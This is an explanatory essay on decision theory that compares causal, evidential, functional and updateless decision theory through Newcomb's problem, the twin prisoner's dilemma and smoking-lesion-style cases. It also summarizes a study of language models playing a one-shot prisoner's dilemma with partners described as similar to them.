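# Test problems that separate rival decision theories

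## What a test problem is, and the four theories it tests

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Nearly all decision theorists agree that she should pick the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by her own standards. They disagree about how to calculate expected utility. In most of life this makes no difference, because the rival calculations lead to the same act. A test problem is a case in which they lead to different acts. It is usually a short story with stipulated odds and sums of money, and quite often an implausibly good predictor of human behaviour. Anyone who feels sure which act is right then has a reason to doubt every theory that favours another.

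Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the established rivals in academic philosophy. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) developed mostly outside it. The blog essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* traces FDT to a long exchange on the web forum LessWrong between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on rationality, and other contributors, especially Wei Dai.

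The essay also illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 20% chance of rain. A walk without an umbrella is worth 10 if the day stays dry and −5 if it rains, and a walk with one is worth 8 if dry and 2 if wet. Weighting each value by its probability gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 without the umbrella and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 with it, so the walker should leave the umbrella at home. Nobody disputes the method here, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it.

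### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and prepared the opaque box accordingly. It contains the million if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. Nozick added that if the predictor expects her to leave her choice to chance, the opaque box stays empty.

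| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Then two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Here it pays $1,000 more in both columns.

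Dominance reasoning works only when the states are independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not study, so not studying dominates. But her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and only 20% if she doesn't. With utilities of 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

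But independence can mean either that the act gives no evidence about the state or that the act has no causal influence on it. The student's columns are not independent of the act in either sense. In Newcomb's problem, the states are independent only in the causal sense, since taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there but has no effect on whether it is.

Neither act dominates if the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Nozick divided them this way in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), which he wrote as a guest author for Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0. The boxes and the money are the same as before. Whether two-boxing dominates therefore depends on which way of dividing the world into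 states is legitimate, and CDT and EDT disagree about that.

Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal version of the dominance principle has counterexamples. They still defend taking both boxes, but they use a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

### Three ways of supposing an act

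To calculate the expected utility of an act, an agent has to suppose that she performs it and ask what would then be true. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write EDT, CDT and FDT as formulas that differ only in how the agent supposes that she performs the act. Let V be the utility of the outcome, ACT the agent's act, and E the expectation under her own probabilities.

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | ACT = *a*).

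The vertical bar stands for conditioning. The agent discards every possibility in which she does something other than *a*, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and takes the average. Conditional on one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and an EDT agent therefore takes one box.

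An EDT agent would one-box even if the predictor were much less than 99% accurate. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000. These are equal at *p* = 0.5005, so she one-boxes if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05% and two-boxes if it is below. The threshold is this low because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the sure one. Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same threshold and saw no paradox.

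An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and an expected payoff conditional on an act with probability zero is undefined. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, EDT ignores such acts, so this agent two-boxes. An EDT agent can assign one-boxing its expected payoff of $990,000 only if she has some doubt about what she will do.

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(ACT = *a*)).

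The "do" operator comes from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning. The agent sets ACT to *a*, recalculates everything causally downstream, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same idea without the notation, saying that an outcome's probability depends on the option causally, not merely evidentially.

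In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act does not affect the contents of the opaque box, so her probability *q* that the box is full is the same whichever act she supposes. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, however accurate the predictor is.

A CDT agent who knows how she reasons knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor very probably foresaw it, so her *q* is near 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from two-boxing, the same amount an EDT agent would expect. The two agents disagree about one-boxing. The EDT agent expects $990,000 from it, while the CDT agent expects $10,000, because she thinks the box is almost certainly empty and would stay empty if she took it alone.

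Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show that EDT and CDT use the same formula for expected utility except in how they weight K, the facts that are not downstream of the act. EDT uses Pr(K | A), the probability of K given the act, while CDT uses the unconditional probability Pr(K). They observe that either choice can easily seem like common sense. An act cannot change K, so it seems that the act should not alter the weights, which is CDT's approach. But it also seems that someone who wants to know how well she will do if she performs an act should look only at the worlds in which she performs it, as EDT does.

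### Subjunctive dependence

FDT is an attempt to keep CDT's method of intervention and still take one box.

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*)).

Here P is the agent's probabilities and G is her map of what depends on what. FDT(P, G) is the output of her decision procedure on those inputs. A CDT agent intervenes on a physical event, the movement of her hand toward one box or two, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure and traces the change through everything that depends on that output.

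Yudkowsky and Soares call two systems subjunctively dependent when their behaviour depends on the output of the same function. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336, because both displays depend on the same sum. No signal passes between the calculators, and their makers may never have met. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, swapping the Paris one for a green one leaves the Tokyo one pink. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

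A good predictor must have some representation of how the agent decides, and if that representation is accurate, it gives the same answer as the agent. So an FDT agent who supposes that her procedure outputs "one box" also supposes that the predictor's model of it gave "one box", allowing a 1% chance of error. Her expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. EDT gives the same figures but uses a different rule, because unlike FDT it would also count a correlation that neither causation nor a shared computation explains.

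One objection to FDT is that an agent who knows she is about to one-box is 99% sure that the million is in the box, so she should take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when she imagines taking both, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, and then the prediction would have been different too. They compare holding the prediction fixed while varying the act to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. A causal decision theorist will reject this answer because the money is a physical object that is in the box or not, and she thinks a choice should depend on what the agent can still affect. Each side accuses the other of holding the wrong facts fixed, and each can define dominance in a way that supports its own choice. Two-boxing dominates if the contents of the box stay fixed, while one-boxing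 does better if the link between act and prediction stays fixed.

FDT faces a problem that CDT does not. A function that returns "one box" on a given input does so as a matter of logic, so an agent who asks what would happen if it returned "two boxes" is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles and have no settled account of them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably enough about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and their formula takes the map G as given. This does little harm in Newcomb's problem, which specifies the link between predictor and agent, but it matters more when the resemblance is loose. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, which is broadly favourable to FDT, raises the case of another agent who runs a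 slightly or moderately different procedure. Nobody has a rule for how much of the other's behaviour the agent may then suppose to vary with her own.

### Choosing a policy

Under UDT, which Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, the agent evaluates and chooses policies instead of individual acts. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make.

An agent following UDT chooses the policy π with the highest E(V | π), using the probabilities it held before any observation. When it observes *x*, it does what π prescribes for *x*.

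Two possible acts and two possible observations give four policies to compare. The agent compares them using her prior, meaning her beliefs before she has seen anything, and carries out the best one even if the observation makes another act look better. In Newcomb's problem she sees nothing relevant before she chooses, so a policy is just an act. If the prediction varies with the policy she supposes, she one-boxes for the same $990,000.

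In ordinary life, planning from the prior and deciding as one goes along lead to the same acts. The expected value of a policy is a sum with one term per observation, and each term is the probability of that observation times the expected utility of the prescribed act given that observation. The agent can maximize each term separately, which is what she does if she waits for the observation and then decides. The equivalence breaks down when somebody else responds to the policy. If a predictor acts on what the agent would do after one observation, that disposition can affect which observation she makes, or what she receives after a different one, so she can no longer maximize each term separately.

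FDT and UDT differ only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies, and that they write the formula with acts because the difference doesn't affect the cases in their paper. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is a similar theory from academic philosophy. Isaacs and Levinstein describe it roughly as the view that an agent should do whatever she would have wanted, at the beginning of her life and before anyone made any predictions, to bind herself to do.

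### How a case counts for or against a theory

Philosophers most often use a test problem to draw out an intuition about the right act. Newcomb's problem produces strong intuitions on both sides. One-boxers point out that taking one box almost certainly yields a million dollars, while taking both almost certainly yields only a thousand. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues for two-boxing with the example of a friend who helped fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice is better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without seeing the signal, or even having such a friend.

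Philosophers disagree about the problem. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 1,071 respondents gave a view on it, and 714 others skipped it or did not know it well enough. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 39.0% for two boxes, 31.2% for one, and 30.8% in the "other" category. A forum post that breaks the same data down by field, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, shows a much stronger preference for two boxes among decision theorists, with 73% for two and 21% for one, though that group numbered only 48. Readers who wrote to Gardner's column preferred one box, by 89 to 37 in the first 148 letters.

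Because opinion is so split, appealing to the right answer in Newcomb's problem persuades mainly people who already accept that answer. Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken, but they do not use Newcomb's problem to argue against it, both for this reason and because FDT agents also one-box, for different reasons than EDT agents. They want a case in which EDT leads to a plainly unreasonable act that the other standard theories avoid. That seems the right standard for any test that relies on intuition, and Newcomb's problem does not meet it.

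When a problem is hard to judge, one approach is to find a clearer problem with the same structure. Nozick imagined a man who would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, and who knows that a gene for a fatal disease also produces scholarly habits. Nozick thought it would be absurd for the man to choose baseball because that choice would be a sign of health. Nozick favoured two-boxing and took the example to support it. But he also warned that whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult may be a reason to decide them differently, and that anyone who argues from a parallel must explain why it is not such a reason.

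Other philosophers judge decision theories by how much money their followers win rather than by intuition. Against the predictor, one-boxers average about $990,000 and two-boxers about $11,000. One-boxers traditionally taunt two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and two-boxers reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares make average utility their main measure of a decision theory. This measure does not necessarily favour EDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, grants that EDT agents end up far richer in Newcomb's problem but denies that this vindicates EDT, because their success does not generalize to other problems. A ranking by average winnings depends on which problems are included, so one problem is not enough to establish it.

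A theory can also fail by its own standards if agents who follow it would pay to be bound to act against it. Suppose a CDT agent is offered a contract that forces her to one-box, before the predictor makes her forecast. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so by CDT's calculation it raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, and she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract. If she is offered the same contract after the forecast, she should refuse it even if it is free. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform the act without the binding, and that a correct theory would not advise its followers to stop using it. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the mismatch and hold that it is not irrational. Under CDT, the mismatch arises because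 signing before the forecast helps to put the million in the box, while one-boxing afterwards does not.

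## The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's choice correlates with the choice of someone else who faces the same problem, rather than with a forecast as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know that they reason the same way from the same considerations, and each cares only about her own money.

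| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. A CDT agent reasons as she does there, concluding that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting pays $1,000 more either way. She and her twin both defect and leave with $1,000 each.

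An EDT agent treats her own act as near-certain evidence of what her twin does. She expects about $1,000,000 if she cooperates and about $1,000 if she defects, so she cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates. She supposes that the procedure she shares with her twin returns "cooperate", then that it returns "defect", and prefers the first result. The exact-twin case therefore separates CDT from EDT and FDT, but not EDT from FDT.

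Standard game theory agrees with CDT here. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares argues that this verdict depends on a hidden assumption. Game theorists assume that the players are rational and know this about each other, which Soares thinks amounts to assuming that they all use CDT. Two players who know that they both use FDT would cooperate, even if they were strangers. An FDT agent who knows that her partner uses CDT would defect, because her partner will defect regardless of what her own decision procedure outputs.

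### Superrationality

The idea that like-minded players should cooperate is older than FDT. Lawrence Davis defended it in 1977 for players who are alike because both are rational. Douglas Hofstadter popularized it as "superrationality", which he discussed in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*. The players' positions are symmetrical, so if each is rational and knows that the others are, they should all reach the same answer. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes. Mutual cooperation is better for everyone, so a superrational player cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) classes this as EDT-style reasoning, although an FDT agent could accept it too.

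The weak point of Hofstadter's argument is its last step, which assumes that either player can choose which matching outcome occurs. That doesn't follow from the players' symmetry, and causal decision theorists reject it. They can agree that two rational players will act alike and still conclude that both will defect.

### Is it the same problem as Newcomb's?

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the two problems differ only in their trappings. As Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, sets it out, each prisoner's position has three features:

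1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two features. Its third is that the agent receives the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand.

Lewis then removes what he considers inessential from that condition. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice doesn't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the money depends on some process whose result could have justified one. Simulation is one such process. One could build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of her situation, and see what it does. The replica could be made of flesh and blood, bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it doesn't have to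 be very good. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. So the prisoner's third condition is a special case of Newcomb's, and the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

The equivalence between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma does not settle what to do in either. Lewis took both boxes and would have defected, however alike the prisoners were. But the equivalence makes it hard to justify one-boxing because the predictor is accurate and then defecting against a twin whose choice predicts yours equally well. It also counters the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too outlandish to matter, since Lewis thought prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life".

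José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that Lewis had left out what the players know. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, divides the objection into two claims. The first is that a prisoner faces a Newcomb problem only if she knows that the other prisoner is similar enough to serve as a simulation of her. The second is that once she knows this, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The natural argument for the second claim is that a prisoner's dilemma needs four outcomes that the player considers real possibilities, and a player who is confident that the other will choose as she does has only two.

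Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. Lewis's argument works even for a replica that does barely better than chance, in which case all four outcomes remain possible. That seems to answer Bermúdez except when the twin is certain to match. One might refuse to call that case a prisoner's dilemma, but CDT and EDT agents would still choose differently in it. Bermúdez has also argued that a prisoner's dilemma is a game between two reasoners, while Newcomb's problem is a choice against a fixed background. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) dismisses this line of objection as a dispute about terms that doesn't settle what the players should do.

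An earlier objection, by Howard Sobel, is more useful because it shows what kind of similarity matters. Suppose a prisoner is 99% sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the other prisoner will. The chance that they match is then about 98%. But if she defected, she would still be 99% sure that the other would cooperate. Her act is therefore no evidence about his, and an EDT agent in her position defects. Badici accepts the example but denies that it counts against Lewis, whose replicas have to resemble each other in how they reason, not merely in what they are likely to do.

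### How similar the twin must be

Let *p* be the probability that the twin matches the agent, whichever act she chooses. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent has the same threshold and cooperates when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

In Lewis's general rule, an EDT agent cooperates if *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the sure gain from defecting divided by the gain from having a partner who cooperates. The formula assumes that defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does.

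| Version of the dilemma | Sure gain from defecting | Gain from partner's cooperation | EDT agent cooperates if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, as above | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |
| Twins, with a larger sure gain | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.55 |
| Badici's prison sentences | 1 year | 9 years | 0.556 |
| Kundu and colleagues' points | 1 point | 2 points | 0.75 |

In the prison version, both prisoners serve nine years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. As *r* approaches 1, the agent needs a twin who is almost certain to make the same choice. At *r* = 1, mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection, so there is no dilemma.

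If the chance of a match differs between the two acts, *p* in Lewis's rule is the average of the two conditional probabilities. This can produce odd advice. Neal imagines an agent who thinks a match is only 20% likely if she cooperates and 90% likely if she defects. The average is 0.55, so an EDT agent cooperates, although she is 80% sure that she will get nothing if she does. Her expected payoff is $200,000 from cooperating and $101,000 from defecting.

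An FDT agent needs to know why the twins match, as well as *p*. Some imperfect twins are still easy for her to handle. Suppose the twin runs exactly her procedure but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such errors weaken subjunctive dependence without removing it, so cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. If the partner is instead an exact copy with probability *b* and otherwise runs an unrelated procedure, cooperating costs her $1,000 for certain and gains her $1,000,000 with probability *b*, so she cooperates if *b* is above 0.001.

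Suppose the partner learned decision theory from the same teacher, weighs the same considerations in a different order, and has agreed with the agent on 95 of 100 past dilemmas. An EDT agent can use the 95% figure. An FDT agent must work out what her partner's procedure would return if her own returned something else, and the two procedures are different functions. They might agree because they share some reasoning, or the agreement might be only a correlation. FDT has no measure of similarity between algorithms that would determine which. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the map of dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the MIRI exchange, Soares says they can handle many simple cases but have no general method. Some researchers avoid the difficulty with programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. FDT gives no threshold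 comparable to EDT's 0.5005 for two ordinary people, who are never exact copies.

### Neal's case for defecting

Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer, using a case whose players resemble each other only loosely. Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer. Each has authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each can still change it to a payment of $1,000 to herself. Neither cares about the other, and they will never meet again. The payoffs are the same as in the twin case, but Alice knows only that she and Sue come from the same population of would-be embezzlers.

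Alice's own choice is a small piece of evidence about that population. If her background knowledge is equivalent to having watched 2*a* such people, of whom *a* cooperated and *a* defected, then cooperating raises her probability that Sue will cooperate from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(4*a* + 2), or about 0.545 when *a* = 5. Neal calculates that this increase is large enough for an EDT agent to cooperate unless her background knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 earlier cases, so EDT agents would cooperate with near strangers.

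Neal thinks this is a mistake, because Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts that of any other embezzler of her type. He compares the case to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone and fills every opaque box if most of the population would one-box. Two-boxers then always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply. Similarly, if embezzlers meet at random and a fraction *q* of them cooperate, cooperators average *q* × $1,000,000 and defectors average $1,000 more.

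Cooperators can earn more on average than defectors if people meet only members of their own group and some groups are more cooperative than others. Suppose two groups of equal size have 90% and 10% cooperators. Cooperators then average $820,000 and defectors $181,000, because most cooperators belong to the cooperative group. Within each group, defectors still average $1,000 more. Neal accepts that cooperators can do better in such a population but would still defect, since nobody controls which group they are in. He attributes the remaining discomfort to a moral intuition against the players' stipulated indifference to each other.

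The random-pairing argument is a good reason to doubt EDT's very low threshold, but a much weaker objection to cooperation between exact twins. Each pair of twins is in effect its own group, in which both cooperate or both defect, so cooperators average $1,000,000 and defectors $1,000. Neal can still say that an agent doesn't control which kind of pair she belongs to. An FDT agent will answer that the output of her procedure determines which kind of pair it is, so the two sides still disagree about what to hold fixed.

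### Language models told that their partner is similar

People have no exact copies, but two AI agents may well run on the same model. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported an experiment on whether language models cooperate more when told that their partner resembles them. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma worth 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 points and the other player got 0. The prompt instructed each model to maximize its own points. It also gave a percentage for how similarly the two players reason when they face the same strategic problem, and said that the other player had the same information. The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples per decision. At this stage, the researchers chose the percentages themselves and did not base them on any measurement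 of similarity.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When the prompt gave a similarity percentage, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

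Several models calculated a threshold of 50% in their written reasoning, which is equivalent to the 0.75 in the table above. They treated the percentage as the chance that the partner copies their choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2 points with that chance, while defecting earns 1 point for certain, so the two choices earn the same on average at 50%. At that level, a cooperator has a 50% chance of matching the partner and a defector is certain to match, which averages to 0.75. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10 points, the calculated threshold fell to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost always at scores between 10% and 30%.

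The written reasoning suggests that the models cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning, and by its classification, the models cited individual gain throughout and mostly showed no concern for the players' total payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. But when told that its partner was 100% similar, Claude Haiku sometimes defected on the grounds that both players would see that defection dominates, which is the causal decision theorist's reply to Hofstadter.

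None of this shows whether the cooperating models reason more like EDT or FDT agents. Both kinds of agent could use the same calculation, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the similarity comes from a shared procedure or only a correlation. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice. The choices also depended on wording. When the prompt described the same scores as percentages of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku always defected.

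Kundu and colleagues then based the score on a measurable quantity, usually the share of benchmark questions on which two models gave the same answer. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests were high, and models that received them achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scores were so low that the models almost always defected. As a control, some prompts attributed the score to die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to either player. An EDT agent should ignore such a score because it is not evidence of what the partner will do, and an FDT agent should ignore it because it does not reflect shared computation. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

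## The smoking lesion and other common-cause problems

CDT agents end up poorer than EDT agents in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theorists respond with cases in which EDT seems to give bad advice. The best known is the smoking lesion, which comes from a 1980 book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In it, a common cause produces both the act and the outcome, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other.

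Yudkowsky and Soares set their version of the smoking lesion problem in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same sums as in Newcomb's problem.

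Suppose that the people who smoke are exactly those with the lesion. An EDT agent then expects $990,000 from refraining, given a 99% chance of survival, and $11,000 from smoking, given a 1% chance, so she refrains. A CDT agent assigns herself the same chance of survival whether she supposes that she smokes or that she refrains. Smoking is therefore worth $1,000 more to her, and she smokes. Causal decision theorists think refraining is plainly irrational, since it deprives the agent of a pleasure and does nothing for her health.

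### Newcomb's problem with the names changed

These are the same expected payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, because changing the names turns one problem into the other. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this explanation to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978).

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposition to take one box, or both | No lesion, or lesion |
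| Forecast fits the disposition (99%) | Health fits the presence or absence of the lesion (99%) |
| Forecast of one box, or of both | No cancer, or cancer |
| Opaque box full, or empty | Agent lives, or dies |
| Agent takes one box, or both | Agent refrains, or smokes |

EDT and CDT agents can reuse their calculations from Newcomb's problem unchanged. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. This lets two-boxers argue by analogy that if refraining is irrational, so is one-boxing.

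An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem, because she models the forecast, but not the cancer, as depending on the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion acts on the agent's preferences. With it she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. She cannot tell which preferences she has, so either of two procedures might be controlling her. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. When the smoke-loving procedure compares the outputs "smoke" and "refrain", *p* stays the same, and so does her chance of survival. Smoking adds only the $1,000 she gains if that procedure is in control, so it is better by *p* × $1,000.

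Advance commitment shows more simply that the two problems differ. A CDT agent would pay to be bound to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast. Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that she has no reason to bind herself in advance to the healthy-looking act in a common-cause problem, because doing so cannot remove a gene or a lesion. This shows that the renaming leaves something out, but not that one-boxing is rational.

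Yudkowsky avoids the smoking story because smoking really does cause cancer, and people tend to reason from what they already believe about the world. His replacement is a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
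| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

If nearly all chewers have the gene and hardly anyone else does, about 89% of chewers die, compared with about 11% of non-chewers. A simple EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene therefore refuses the gum, even though chewing it would lower her risk either way.

### Faults in the case, and the tickle defence

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the smoking lesion only because of its history, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is contrived, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Someone who loves smoking would normally know that she does. They also argue that EDT agents refrain whether or not they have the lesion, so in a population of EDT agents smoking would not be evidence of having it. The agent can expect the correlation to hold for her only if the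 people around her decide by some other method and she doesn't know it. In that case she has been misinformed, and her bad choice is weak evidence against EDT.

A forum discussion, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, adds that the question is ill defined if the lesion interferes with the agent's ability to reason. She may then be unable to carry out some of the strategies under discussion.

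Eells's defence of EDT is known as the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion affects behaviour only by producing an urge to smoke, a "tickle", which everyone with the lesion feels and nobody else does. An agent who notices the urge already knows that she has the lesion. Her chance of survival is 1% whatever she does, so refraining is worth $10,000 and smoking is worth $11,000. The reference page *Evidential Decision Theory* describes the urge as "screening off" smoking from cancer, meaning that the two no longer correlate once the agent takes the urge into account. The defence fails if the lesion affects her choice by some route that she cannot observe. Its proponents also believe that it leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which would be a problem for one-boxers who like EDT for its verdict there.

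### Cases meant to escape these faults

Critics of EDT therefore want a case in which self-knowledge does not help. *Functional Decision Theory* offers one, the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and making her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

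Suppose she is convinced that she always takes the $1 unless a ray hits her. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had hit her, for a net loss of $900. An EDT agent with this belief takes the $1, which makes the belief true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because neither the act nor the output of the decision procedure affects cosmic rays.

The correlation comes from the agent's own habit, together with the rare event that breaks it. Accurate knowledge of that habit preserves the correlation, so the tickle defence does not help. But EDT favours the $1 only if the agent is very confident that she would take it without a ray. Her probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100, must be above about 9.9%, which requires the chance that she would have chosen the $100 without a ray to be less than about nine times the chance of a ray. An agent with ordinary doubts about herself takes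 the $100, and once she expects to take it, taking the $1 becomes the sign of a ray. The case shows that EDT can endorse a foolish habit in someone who already has it, but not that EDT would lead anyone into the habit.

If a predictor looks only at eye colour, an agent who knows her own eye colour gets no further evidence about the prediction from her choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in defence of FDT, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. The agent has blue eyes and knows that the predictor bases her forecast on eye colour alone. The forecast is right about 99% of people like her, but it does not depend on her decision procedure, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. CDT and EDT agents also take both, the EDT agent because she already knows her eye colour. If she did not know it, and people with other eye colours mostly took one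 box, she would take one box as a sign that her eyes were not blue. An FDT agent would still take both, because a predictor's accuracy alone is not enough to make her take one.

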